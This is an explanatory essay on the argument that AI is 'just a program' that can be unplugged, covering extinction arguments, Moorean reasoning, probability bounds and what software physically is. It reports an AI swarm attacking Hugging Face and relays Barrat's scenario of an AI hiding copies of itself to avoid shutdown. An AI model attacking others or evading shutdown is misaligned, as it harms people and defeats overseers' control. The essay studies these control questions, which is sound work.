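# "It's just a program, unplug it": whether software can physically harm people and whether AI can be switched off

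## What does "it's just a program, unplug it" claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people use their intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Some researchers, and more recently the heads of several AI companies, warn that AI more capable than people could escape human control. The most serious version of the warning is that it could then kill everyone. Many people reject this without looking for a mistake in the reasoning, because they are more confident in a simpler argument: an AI is a computer program, a program cannot touch anyone, and somebody can turn it off if it misbehaves.

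US President Donald Trump made a brief version of this claim in September 2026. Asked about AI going rogue, he said "We'll always have something to stop them" and described that something as "a little gear", according to Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). The remark was part of a wider dispute. In July, a swarm of AI systems from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, then called for slower development and more government oversight. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that Trump answered on social media that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaking by telephone to a hall of technology executives, he promised that "the robots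 will not be taking over", according to Basu's *"I am the Hoax Buster"* (2026). It is unclear what he meant by the gear, though his post about the president suggests a person with the authority to order a stop more than a device.

The idea of unplugging AI is about as old as the field. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined keeping thinking machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even if we could, humanity would still feel greatly humbled. In another radio talk that year, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

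Later sceptics have relied more confidently on the off switch. For example, the science writer Michael Shermer, in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017), quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who suggested that people would notice a dangerous AI and then "go about turning these computers off". Shermer also quoted the robotics engineer Alan Winfield, who said that disaster depends on a sequence of five ifs, the last of which is "if we fail to pull the plug". Shermer himself argued that because AI had developed more slowly than its enthusiasts predicted, engineers had time to build in checks at each stage, such as the "big red button" that Google's AI company DeepMind had worked on. AI has not developed slowly since 2017, so this version of the argument has lost some of its support.

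The April 2023 forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* groups Shermer with two other sceptics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the economics writer Noah Smith. (Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant; Skynet is the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) The post summarises their objections as "Just turn the computer off, bro" and traces them to everyday experience, in which computers are not dangerous and have no arms or legs to hurt anyone with. This seems right as a summary of a popular feeling, but it fits these three sceptics rather unevenly.

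Aaronson's view fits the claim "it's just a program, unplug it" least well. In March 2023, during a year of safety research at OpenAI, he wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* that the causal story from the training of OpenAI's next model to the death of all life had "a few too many gaps". Someone can object to those gaps without thinking programs are harmless. Earlier that month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he had put the chance that the race to build such systems would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He did call it plausible that AI would remain a set of tools that can no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. But in that essay it is the worried who would have him unplug a cleverer being, using "the physical muscles that I have and it lacks", and this strikes him as the act of a school bully.

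Smith (2023), *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude", is a full defence of the harmlessness claim, which holds that software cannot physically injure or kill anyone because it has no body. Large language models (LLMs) are the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Smith listed ways in which humanity might soon die, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and found no plausible mechanism by which an LLM could cause any of them. He argued that LLMs only talk, and only when a person tells them to. He added that a terrorist could find a weapon recipe with a search engine, and that if a chatbot could talk people into destroying themselves, some cult or despot would have done so sooner or later anyway. Smith limited his argument to the LLMs of the day, and allowed that a more general AI might eventually exist and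 "might indeed kill us all".

### The argument it is meant to answer

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have reduced the case for extinction to two premises and a conclusion. In slightly simpler words than those of Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, it runs:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
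2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI puts the existence of humanity at risk.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. In this literature, it usually arises through self-improvement. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better at it than people could design a still better one, and so on. People are then supposed to lose control because it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. The second premise, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, implies that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything within reach, including people, as raw material. The conclusion is only that there is a risk, so one can accept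 it without thinking extinction is certain or even likely.

Müller and Cannon think the argument fails, but their objection concerns what a superintelligence would want, not whether it could be unplugged. They accept each premise on a suitable reading, but argue that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two. In the first premise it covers everything people can do with their minds, including reflecting on their goals and revising them on ethical grounds. In the second it means only skill at reaching a given goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument needs only this skill. An AI deciding whether to give up its goal of making paperclips has to judge by some standard, and its standard is that same goal, so it will nearly always keep it.

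The unplugging objection is about what a superintelligence could do, so it bears on the second half of the first premise. Someone can accept that superintelligence is coming and that its goals may be dreadful, and still deny that it "would be out of human control". The switch-off claim, that people can turn any AI system off before it does serious harm, denies this directly. The harmlessness claim challenges it indirectly. A program that nobody controls but that cannot affect anyone is a nuisance at most, so the argument works only if "out of control" includes some power to act on the physical world against people's wishes. The two-premise version does not mention this power, and the harmlessness claim denies that software could have it.

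### The intuition in premises

Put as an argument of its own, the intuition looks like this:

1. An AI system is software.
2. Software has no physical means of killing anyone (the harmlessness claim).
3. Whoever runs a piece of software can switch it off before it does serious harm (the switch-off claim).
4. Therefore AI cannot kill everyone.

The slogan contains two arguments. Premises 1 and 2 yield the conclusion without premise 3, because if no software can ever kill, it does not matter whether anybody can stop it. Premises 1 and 3 also yield it without premise 2, because even software that can kill is no threat if people always stop it in time. This partly explains why the intuition persists in conversation. An objector who describes an AI taking over a factory is told that someone would pull the plug, and an objector who describes an AI copying itself beyond anyone's reach is told that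 it would still be only a program.

However, each argument needs its claim to hold without exception. If premise 2 becomes "software usually cannot kill", or premise 3 becomes "people can usually switch it off", the conclusion is only about how likely disaster is. For AI to kill everyone, some system must have the means (M) and people must fail to stop it in time (F). The chance of disaster is therefore at most P(M) × P(F given M), the chance that a system has the means multiplied by the chance that people fail to stop it if it does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that M and F each have a one in ten chance and that neither affects the other. The chance of disaster is then at most one in a hundred. But M and F may well go together, because a system connected to a great many machines has more means of doing harm and is probably also harder to stop. In that case, the upper limit is higher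 than one in a hundred, even if the overall chance of each is still one in ten.

Premise 2 can also be read as claiming only that software has no body, which is true but almost trivial. That doesn't mean software cannot cause a death, since a general can cause deaths without ever touching the enemy. To conclude that software cannot kill, one must also assume that no machine or person would do the killing on its behalf. Smith's essay handles this point better than most because it considers these intermediaries one at a time.

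The "can" in premise 3 holds only if people notice the danger, have a way to stop the AI system, and use it. Schmidt's two questions already distinguish the first condition from the last. A kill switch, meaning any arrangement for stopping an AI system in an emergency, meets only the second, even if the law requires one, as some lawmakers propose.

### What there is to unplug

Premise 1 is true, but "software" suggests a program on a machine in the room, and most of today's AI is not like that.

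The core of an AI system is a model, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers create the model's behaviour by running a training process that adjusts a huge quantity of numbers, called weights, until the outputs come out well, rather than by writing it out rule by rule. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. Some companies guard their weights, while others let anyone download them. Models that anyone can download are called open-weight models, and no single owner can switch off every copy of one.

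A model does nothing until another program, such as a chatbot, gives it an input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run some code. The surrounding software carries out the command and gives the result back to the model as its next input. This cycle repeats until the task is done. In this way, a model that outputs only text can book a flight or change a database.

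Smith came to think the 2023 essay had missed this. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he pointed out that a chatbot is only a user interface, while an LLM is an underlying technology with many other uses. LLMs had learned to write computer code, which is also a language, and to do whole programming jobs on their own. Smith still thought the old argument was correct for the chatbots of early 2023, and he still expected AI to need people to act for it in the physical world for years to come. But he was now much more worried about catastrophe, above all about a terrorist using AI to design viruses and break into the laboratories that could make them.

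Large models mostly run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. A question typed into a laptop usually goes to one of these buildings, which may be in another country. Unplugging the laptop ends that conversation, but the model keeps running for everyone else.

### Which AI, which copy, how much harm

People who argue about the intuition often have different claims in mind. Some mean current systems, while others mean any system that people might ever build. Readers told Smith in 2023 that hardly anyone concerned with AI safety feared the chatbots then on sale, and that the fear was about later systems. The extinction argument is about superintelligence, so a true statement about present software doesn't refute it unless there is some reason to expect future software to be the same in the relevant way. Shermer offered such a reason in a later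 *Skeptic* essay, *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. He argued that technology improves in small steps, so people would see the danger coming and have time to reprogram the machine. The strength of this argument depends on how large the steps turn out to be and whether the danger becomes visible before it does harm.

The same essay relays the filmmaker James Barrat's reply that a machine far cleverer than people would have foreseen the plug and might have hidden copies of itself on other computers. Whether or not this scenario is plausible, it shows that "switch it off" can mean stopping one copy or stopping all of them. It is almost trivially true that people can stop a program when the only copy runs on their own machine. But the conclusion that AI cannot kill everyone requires that, for every copy of every dangerous system, somebody is able and willing to stop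 it. With an open-weight model, strangers in many countries have copies, and the developer can switch off only those on its own computers.

The warnings that provoked Trump covered different amounts of harm. Müller and Cannon distinguish existential risk, which they explain in terms of human extinction, from the wider class of catastrophic risk, which includes very large and lasting damage that humanity may survive. The warnings covered both. Amodei's most immediate worry, as ABC News reported it, was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but far less severe than everyone dying. A single death caused by software would refute the harmlessness claim as stated, but would show almost nothing about whether AI could kill eight billion people. People can also doubt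 that AI will cause extinction without thinking it harmless. Müller and Cannon reject the argument for extinction but still hold that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage.

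## When may you reject an argument because you are sure its conclusion is false?

A well-known piece of algebra appears to prove that 1 equals 2. Many readers don't notice at first that one line divides both sides by zero, but they are right to be sure that there is a mistake. Many people treat the extinction argument the same way. They may not be able to say which step is wrong, but they are surer that AI will not kill everyone than that every step is right. Philosophers have argued for about a century over when this is reasonable, mostly in response to G. E. Moore.

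### Moore's hands

In *A Defence of Common Sense*, Moore (1925) listed things he claimed to know with certainty. He had a body, which had once been much smaller and had never been far from the surface of the earth. The earth had existed for many years before his birth. His mantelpiece was, as he wrote, nearer to him than his bookcase. He added that very many other people had often known the same sorts of thing about themselves. He thought all this too obvious to be worth stating, except that it conflicted with the views of some philosophers. His opponents were sceptics, who argue that nobody can know whether anything exists outside their own mind, and idealists, who deny that such things as matter or time are real.

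Immanuel Kant called it a scandal that philosophers could not prove the existence of things outside us. In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) answered by holding up both hands, saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluding that external things exist. He insisted that the proof was perfectly rigorous and that people settle ordinary disputes the same way. If one person says that a page contains three misprints and another doubts it, the first can prove it by pointing to them. Someone who suspected that one of Moore's hands was artificial could check by pressing it. Moore admitted that he could not prove he wasn't dreaming, but he didn't think he had to, because people can know things that they cannot prove.

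This reply is persuasive mainly because of a comparison that Moore makes more plainly in other papers. William Lycan collects the passages in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* (2001). In one, Moore considers four assumptions behind a sceptical argument of Bertrand Russell's. He agrees with three, but he is less certain of any of the four than he is that he knows the thing in front of him is a pencil, and he says it would not be rational to be as certain of them as he is of that. This is Moorean confidence, which means being so sure of an everyday belief that one trusts it over any argument against it.

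### Turning an argument round

A typical sceptical argument runs:

1. If Moore knows that he has hands, he can rule out that he is dreaming.
2. Moore cannot rule out that he is dreaming.
3. Therefore Moore does not know that he has hands.

The argument is valid, meaning that its premises cannot both be true while its conclusion is false. It follows that nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion. Something has to go, but logic does not settle what. The sceptic keeps the premises. Moore keeps his hands, and argues:

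1. If Moore knows that he has hands, he can rule out that he is dreaming.
2. Moore knows that he has hands.
3. Therefore Moore can rule out that he is dreaming.

The reversed argument is just as valid. (Some philosophers instead agree with the sceptic about dreaming but reject the "if" sentence, which also avoids the sceptic's conclusion about hands.) The American philosopher William Rowe named this reversal the "G. E. Moore shift" in a 1979 paper on whether suffering is evidence against the existence of God. Rowe argued that a good and all-powerful God would prevent pointless suffering, that pointless suffering occurs, and that there is therefore no such God. A believer who is surer that God exists than that some suffering is pointless can reverse the argument and conclude that no suffering is pointless. Rowe was an atheist but thought this was the believer's best reply.

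People also describe this with the saying "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", which Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains with examples. Modus ponens is reasoning forwards, from "if A then B" and A to B, and modus tollens is reasoning backwards, from "if A then B" and not-B to not-A.

Someone who applies the Moorean shift to AI starts from the belief that AI will not kill everyone and infers that the extinction argument has a false premise. But Müller and Cannon's version concludes only that there is a risk, and most people accept that there is a risk of a house fire while being nearly certain that there won't be one. To reject that version in the same way, one has to be sure that the risk is too small to matter, which is a stronger belief and harder to support.

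### How much doubt the premises must carry

Lycan describes a valid argument as an invitation to compare plausibility: of the premises and the denial of the conclusion, which is the least believable? Probability theory makes the comparison more exact. Let the doubt about a statement be the probability that it is false, so that someone who is 90% sure of it has a doubt of 0.1. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. Adams and Levine present this as an elementary theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces it to work by Patrick Suppes in 1966. For a conclusion C and premises with doubts d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ:

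P(C) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to show how the probabilities of a valid argument's premises set a minimum for the probability of its conclusion. Suppose the box is one unit long and two broken matches lie lengthwise in it, one 0.9 units long and the other 0.8. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is also at least 0.7.

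Here is a crude version of the extinction argument with three premises and a more definite conclusion:

1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. Any superintelligence that they build will try to do something that would kill everyone.
3. Nobody will stop it in time.
4. Therefore AI will kill everyone.

Suppose someone gives each of the three premises a probability of 0.9, though few people would be that confident of the second. Each premise then has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 30%, even if no two are ever false together. That leaves at least a 70% chance that all three premises are true, in which case the conclusion is true as well. This person must therefore give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.7, and cannot consistently call every premise very likely and the conclusion ridiculous.

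Someone who is 99% sure that AI will not kill everyone has a doubt of 0.99 about the conclusion, so their doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 0.99. Divided evenly, that is at least 0.33 each, which leaves a confidence of at most about 0.67 in each premise. Confidence as high as 0.67 in each is consistent with being 99% sure only if the premises are hardly ever false together. If they are independent, 0.67 for each gives about 0.30 for all three, and the conclusion must be at least that likely. To get down to 0.01 with independent premises, one would have to put each at roughly 0.22. Someone who thinks each premise is more likely than not, and that the three are independent, therefore cannot consistently be 99% sure that the conclusion is false.

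The number of premises matters too. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.9, the doubts about them add up to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the conclusion. Edgington's extreme example is a lottery with a million tickets. "Ticket 1 won't win" is almost certainly true, and so is the same statement about every other ticket, but together they imply that no ticket will win, which is false. An argument with many likely premises can therefore have an unlikely conclusion. This supports Aaronson's complaint about gaps in the causal story and, to some extent, Winfield's five ifs. If each "if" has a probability of 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.5.

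However, adding up every doubt can overstate the case against an argument, because arguments often support their conclusion in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a refined version of the theorem that allows for this. Suppose a conclusion needs premise A together with either B or C, and someone gives A a probability of 0.9 and B and C 0.8 each. Simply adding the doubts gives 0.5. But the conclusion still follows without B as long as C holds, so the doubts about B and C count only half each, and the total is 0.3. Similarly, if an AI system could do its damage either through machines it had broken into or through people it had paid, doubting each of these a little weakens the argument only slightly. Weakening it much would take strong doubts about both, for reasons that could be true together.

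The theorem does not determine which probabilities to revise. Someone who gives each premise 0.9 and the conclusion 0.01 has made a mistake, but they can satisfy the inequality by raising the conclusion to 0.7, lowering the premises, or doing some of each. To choose between these, they have to ask what each probability was based on, which is where philosophers disagree about Moore.

### When common sense may win

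Lycan defends the shift with an example. The idealist J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal, which would mean that nobody ever has breakfast before lunch. But Moore always had breakfast before lunch, and remembered doing so that day. One of McTaggart's premises was that being past or future is a property that an event has by itself, and the only support for this was that it seemed true to him. Lycan thinks it would be odd to give up Moore's belief about breakfast rather than that premise. You don't need to find out which of McTaggart's premises is false, or even what they all are.

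Lycan limits this, so we may not ignore an argument merely because its conclusion is unwelcome. In his view, evidence can completely overturn a common-sense belief, but a purely philosophical premise cannot. Explorers and astronomers corrected the common-sense belief that the earth was flat and motionless, and chemists and physicists showed that a granite boulder is mostly empty space. Fuqua (2021) likewise treats Mooreanism as a view about how to do philosophy, one that people with very different theories of knowledge can share.

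The extinction argument is only partly philosophical. One of its premises is the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This is perhaps the sort of premise that Lycan would have us distrust when it conflicts with everyday belief. But whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect is an engineering question, as is much of the question of whether people could control it, and new evidence comes in every month. So even on Lycan's account, someone who rejects the extinction argument on the basis of common sense still has to look at this evidence.

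Thomas Kelly, in a 2005 paper that asks whether the sceptic can win, wanted a firmer basis for Moore's reply. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* (2013), sets out the argument and attacks it. Both agree that Moore's comparison does not settle the matter by itself, because a first impression of which claim is more plausible can be wrong. For example, mathematicians conclude that there are exactly as many even positive whole numbers as positive whole numbers, because one can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without leaving any number over. They rely on the principle that two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. This principle at first seems less obvious than the belief it overturns, that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones.

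Kelly therefore relied on a different comparison, between general principles and judgements about particular cases. Philosophers often abandon a general principle because of a single convincing counterexample, so a great many counterexamples should count for even more. The sceptic's argument depends on some general principle about knowledge that conflicts with every ordinary judgement of the form "I know that there is a table here", so we should reject the principle. If this argument works, it protects a large body of judgements about cases against a principle that contradicts them, but it does not protect a hunch about the future.

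Rinard doubts that it works even for tables. Suppose a gambler thinks, after every long run of heads, that tails is now more likely, and then learns that each toss of a fair coin is equally likely to come up either way. This one principle contradicts a lifetime of particular judgements, and it is sensible for the gambler to give them up, because they all came from the same confusion. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails.

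Kelly's argument has a more basic problem when applied to AI. The general claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control doesn't contradict any of the countless cases in which people have switched off phones, lifts and laptops. It could be true even if every off switch ever pressed worked perfectly, because nobody has pressed one on a superintelligence. Those cases are evidence about future machines only if future machines will be similar in the relevant way, and whether they will be is what is in dispute.

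Rinard also gives a positive argument, starting from Lycan's own concession that science can correct common sense. Einstein's special theory of relativity conflicts with common sense because it implies that whether two events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference. The rival neo-Lorentzian theory keeps common sense by holding that one frame is the correct one. Both theories predict the same observations, so no experiment could tell them apart. Most physicists and philosophers prefer Einstein's because it is simpler, but it is a philosophical assumption that simpler theories deserve more belief. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so anyone who gives up common sense here accepts that a philosophical assumption can outweigh it. Rinard argues that if this can happen once, nobody can dismiss an argument merely because its premises are philosophical.

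Rinard uses a story to answer the objection that beliefs about simultaneity are easier to give up than beliefs about one's own hands. Doctors can cure cancer with a drug made from human hands, so they ask for donors and promise them replacements that look and feel exactly the same. A donor who wakes up after the operation with hands that seem unchanged should believe that they are artificial. Everything the donor sees and feels is consistent with having real hands, but a reliable source has said otherwise, and a conspiracy of doctors is less likely than that the hands are artificial.

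Rinard seems to intend the story to show that evidence can defeat even the firmest common-sense beliefs, given a modest assumption about which explanation is better. The story is less persuasive about purely philosophical arguments, because it relies so heavily on the doctors' testimony. For AI, the disagreement matters less than it might, since Lycan and Rinard both accept that evidence can defeat common sense.

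### "Absurd" and "someone will switch it off"

Trump and Schmidt rejected the same conclusion. Trump called it a "hoax" without giving a reason that readers can check, while Schmidt gave one by pointing to the off switch.

Schmidt doubts the last of the argument's three premises, that nobody will stop the AI in time. Someone who is 99% sure that this premise is false can accept the other two completely and still be 99% sure that AI will not kill everyone in the way described. Other people can then investigate who has the switch, what it controls, and whether it has worked in trials. Someone who only calls the conclusion absurd must also have doubts about the premises that add up to 99%, but nobody can tell which premises they doubt or what evidence would change their mind.

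Lycan discusses a similar complaint about Moore from the philosopher Michael Williams, who objected that even a successful Moorean reply leaves us ignorant of what is wrong with the sceptic's argument. Lycan grants this, and recommends Gilbert Harman's suggestion that after turning an argument round, we go back and work out which premise to deny, and why. In the proof that 1 equals 2, this means finding the division by zero. This is worth doing even for someone who was right to reject the conclusion.

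A specific reason for being sure may turn out to be false. If somebody says they are 99% sure because of the off switch, and the off switch then fails, they should become less sure or give another reason. If they stay 99% sure, their confidence probably never depended on the switch.

However, someone who calls a conclusion "absurd" may have a sensible reason in mind. For example, people have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not come. This is a reason for caution about any new prediction, although nobody would be left to record a correct one. Once somebody states this reason, others can examine it, for instance by asking how closely the failed predictions resemble the new one.

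### An observed hand and an unbuilt machine

People who say AI can be switched off often have the sort of confidence Moore had that his hands existed. But the list of things Moore claims to know in *A Defence of Common Sense* covers only the present and the past. He mentions having had expectations about the future, but he does not claim to know that any of them will come true.

"I have hands" reports something that the speaker can see and feel, and that a doubter can check by touch. "People can switch off any future AI" is a forecast about machines that nobody has built, and it lacks three of the seven marks of a common-sense proposition that Lycan lists. The first is that the proposition concerns something that somebody has noted at a particular place and time, as "I turned my laptop off last night" does. Another is that the general belief behind the proposition is too obvious to mention,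 but executives and politicians mention the off switch in interviews. The last of the three is that denying that belief, without some special context, would suggest a psychological abnormality more than a mistake. Turing expected machines to take control, and people who disagree can simply think he was mistaken.

Forecasts can still deserve great confidence. People are right to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, though Rinard would say that nobody is justified in being completely certain of it. But the same sun has risen every day on record, whereas the claim that AI can be switched off is about machines that would differ from all earlier ones in the respect that matters most, because they would be more capable than the people who control the switch.

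It also covers many machines. Suppose there are a thousand dangerous systems, and someone is 99.9% sure of being able to stop each one. The thousand 0.1% doubts add up to 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any confidence that people can stop them all. If the systems fail independently, the chance of stopping every one is about 37%. If whatever defeats one switch would defeat them all, the chance could be as high as 99.9%. As with the lottery tickets, someone can be sure of stopping each system without being sure of stopping them all.

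Lycan borrows a story from the philosopher Barry Stroud that fits the off switch rather well. Somebody has murdered a duke in a country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone in the house from the duke's secretary, eliminates every name but the butler's, and announces that the butler did it. The master detective points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be silly for the apprentice to reply that the list must be complete because the butler did it. Stroud thought Moore was in the apprentice's position. Lycan disagreed, because the apprentice had blundered by trusting a list from a possible accomplice, and Moore had made no such mistake about his hands.

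Someone who is sure AI can be switched off because every computer they have known had an off switch is closer to the apprentice, since their experience is of laptops and phones. Barrat's suggestion of hidden copies is like the suggestion of an extra guest in the house. It may be wrong, but replying "we can always switch it off" assumes the very point in dispute. To refute the suggestion, someone would have to show that there are no such copies, or that people could find and stop them.

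### How sure is sure enough

Edgington describes two people who both believe that there will be no storm at sea. One is virtually certain and takes a boat out, while the other thinks a storm is only somewhat less likely than not and stays on land. Saying only that both "believe" it leaves out the difference in confidence that explains their behaviour. In the same way, "I believe that we could switch it off" can mean anything from a slight leaning to near certainty, and the difference matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake.

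If you are 95% sure that the switch will work, you accept a 5% chance that it will not. The chance of extinction is lower than 5%, because the other premises also have to be true. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a one in two chance that people build a superintelligence, and a one in two chance that it would then try to do something that would kill everyone. If the switch has a 5% chance of failing in those circumstances, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1 in 80. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected 100 million deaths. To bring the chance of disaster down to one in a million by relying on the switch alone, you would have to be about 99.9996% sure that it would work.

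People can dispute the two halves, and someone who puts them far lower can rely much less on the switch. But the 5% must be the chance that the switch fails against a system that is already more capable than people and is doing something they would want to stop. Ordinary software does nothing to prevent being switched off, so confidence gained from switching it off is about an easier case.

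## Why does the thought seem so certain?

"Just unplug it" seems obvious, even to some people who build AI, but hardly anyone who says it has worked out the chance that unplugging would fail. At least four things seem to make people so certain: years of living with harmless computers, a picture of software as text, an assumption that something needs hands to have power over the world, and a view of AI as a tool with no aims of its own. All four have some truth in them, but they fit a desktop computer much better than they fit other machines.

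### Years of harmless computers

At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, the moderator, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked Helen Greiner whether her Roomba had ever killed everyone. Greiner, a co-founder of the company that makes the robot vacuum cleaners, said it certainly had not. The worst accident the company had thought of was a Roomba dragging embers out of a fireplace and setting the house alight, and even that had never happened. She said that if a Roomba gets "uppity", you give it a whack. She also described how people lose their fear of machines, saying they used to worry about HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, until they had a computer on their own desk and watched it crash.

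This is real evidence, and there is a lot of it. Someone who has shut down a computer every night for thirty years has done so about 11,000 times. If it worked every time, a rule of thumb in statistics (divide three by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below about 0.03% each time. But the rule assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones, and the earlier ones had a good deal in common. There was one machine, its user could reach it, it did nothing to oppose its user, and stopping it cost at worst an unsaved document. Other systems meet fewer of these conditions:

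| Condition | Home computer | Bank's payment system | AI agent run across several data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Yes | No, back-ups take over if one fails | No |
| In reach | Yes | Only for some of the bank's staff | Only for some staff of the companies running it |
| Does not oppose its user | Yes, malware aside | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Cheap to stop | Yes | No | Depends on who relies on it |

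If a bank's payment system stops, customers may be unable to buy food and firms may be unable to pay wages. The blog Conscious Entities makes a similar point about air traffic control. A colleague of the blogger's used to say that you could pull the plug on any computer that "got cheeky", and the blog replies that controllers would then have to land the planes with pencil and paper. It adds that simpler back-up systems and manual controls can keep the risk within reason, which seems right. Banks, too, take systems down for maintenance. So people can control machines that fail most of these conditions, but they do it with procedures, spare equipment and trained staff, and switching off a laptop doesn't show whether those are in place.

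Even an AI that only played a board game used more than one machine. John Giannandrea, who then led Google's AI teams, told the 2018 debate that the company's Go program, AlphaGo, practised on thousands of computers at once. An agent running in several data centres might keep running after losing one, if its operators had set it up that way.

Perhaps the most important condition is that the software does nothing to stop people switching it off, because home computers and payment systems both meet it. The main exception in everyday life is malware, which criminals write to hide and reinstall itself, and which is also the software people find hardest to remove. AI agents may never behave like that, and whether they would have any reason to is a separate question.

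In a March 2026 debate included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), Eric Schmidt was still recommending the off switch. He predicted that by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant, "and you can turn it off if you don't like it". Like unplugging a laptop, that would end only your own use of the model. Schmidt also thought that other AI systems would keep AI under control, and that people would have to decide what to allow once AI began to improve itself, so his case about superintelligence didn't rest on the off switch.

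### An equation and a running machine

The statistician Cynthia Rush, on the same panel, described an AI model as an equation that turns a question into an answer. Rush found it hard to see it becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term, because it was "still math at the bottom". Written out, the equation would take a stack of paper a mile high, and a stack of paper seems harmless.

But "program" has two senses. It can mean an abstract object, like an equation or a tune, which weighs nothing and can be on a thousand machines. It can also mean a physical process in which a chip switches electric currents. This process changes what is in the computer's memory and can also move other equipment. The encyclopedia article *Hardware and Software* gives the example of a printer.

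Philosophers disagree about how the two senses fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, James Moor argued in 1978 that the distinction between software and hardware is useful in practice but does not mark two kinds of thing. He counted the belief that it does among three myths of computer science. We can describe any program symbolically, as encoded instructions, or physically, as instructions stored in some medium. Moor held that every program has a physical form, even if it is only ink on paper, and some early programs were patterns of levers.

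Timothy Colburn calls software a "concrete abstraction", because defining it takes both a language to describe it and circuits to carry it out. Nurbay Irmak objects that this gives software contradictory properties, since concrete things have a location and abstract things don't. For Irmak, software is an abstract thing that people make, and it can outlive all its physical copies if somebody remembers the algorithm. (Nobody could memorise the weights of a large model, so destroying every copy probably would be the end of it, though people could train another one much like it.)

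This dispute matters less here than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of the writers involved agree that a program can also be treated as a sequence of physical operations. Its example is a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. Someone wants such an app, and a specification requires it to keep a list of numbers and check each incoming call against the list. An algorithm sets out the steps, a programmer writes them in a programming language, and another program translates them into instructions for the chip. The chip then carries out the instructions, and the phone stays silent. Everything before that last stage is thought or text, but if the app malfunctions and blocks the owner's friends, real people can't get through.

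In the slogan "it's just a program, unplug it", the meaning of "program" seems to shift from an abstract object to a physical process. The first half is comforting if it refers to the abstract object, which has no location and can't push anything. The second half makes sense only for the physical process, since nobody can unplug an abstract object. If "program" means the physical process throughout, the first half becomes "it is just a process in a machine that may be connected to other machines", which is much less comforting. Müller and Cannon accused the extinction argument of a similar shift in the meaning of "intelligence".

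The physical side is easier to overlook in a home computer, a warm box with a fan, than in a data centre. Kate Crawford, who studies the minerals, energy and labour that go into AI, said in the 2026 debate that the big technology companies were together spending $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

Rush may have meant that there is no mind in the mathematics to want anything, which is a better argument than "equations are harmless". Another panellist answered the "just math" argument by saying that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill you, but that this doesn't make tigers fake. Whether any AI is as dangerous as a tiger remains open, but we can't tell from what it is made of.

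### Whose hands?

In 2018 Greiner reminded the panel that an intelligent machine would also need sensors and mechanical parts. Tyson agreed that software without "the physical means to enact what it's supposed to" is "just a box". The physicist Max Tegmark objected that a box could detect breast cancer from a photograph. A doctor who trusted the result might then treat the patient. Another panellist, the computer scientist Michael Wellman, pointed to Wall Street, where programs were already making trades on their own. Payment software also moves people's wages without any mechanical parts.

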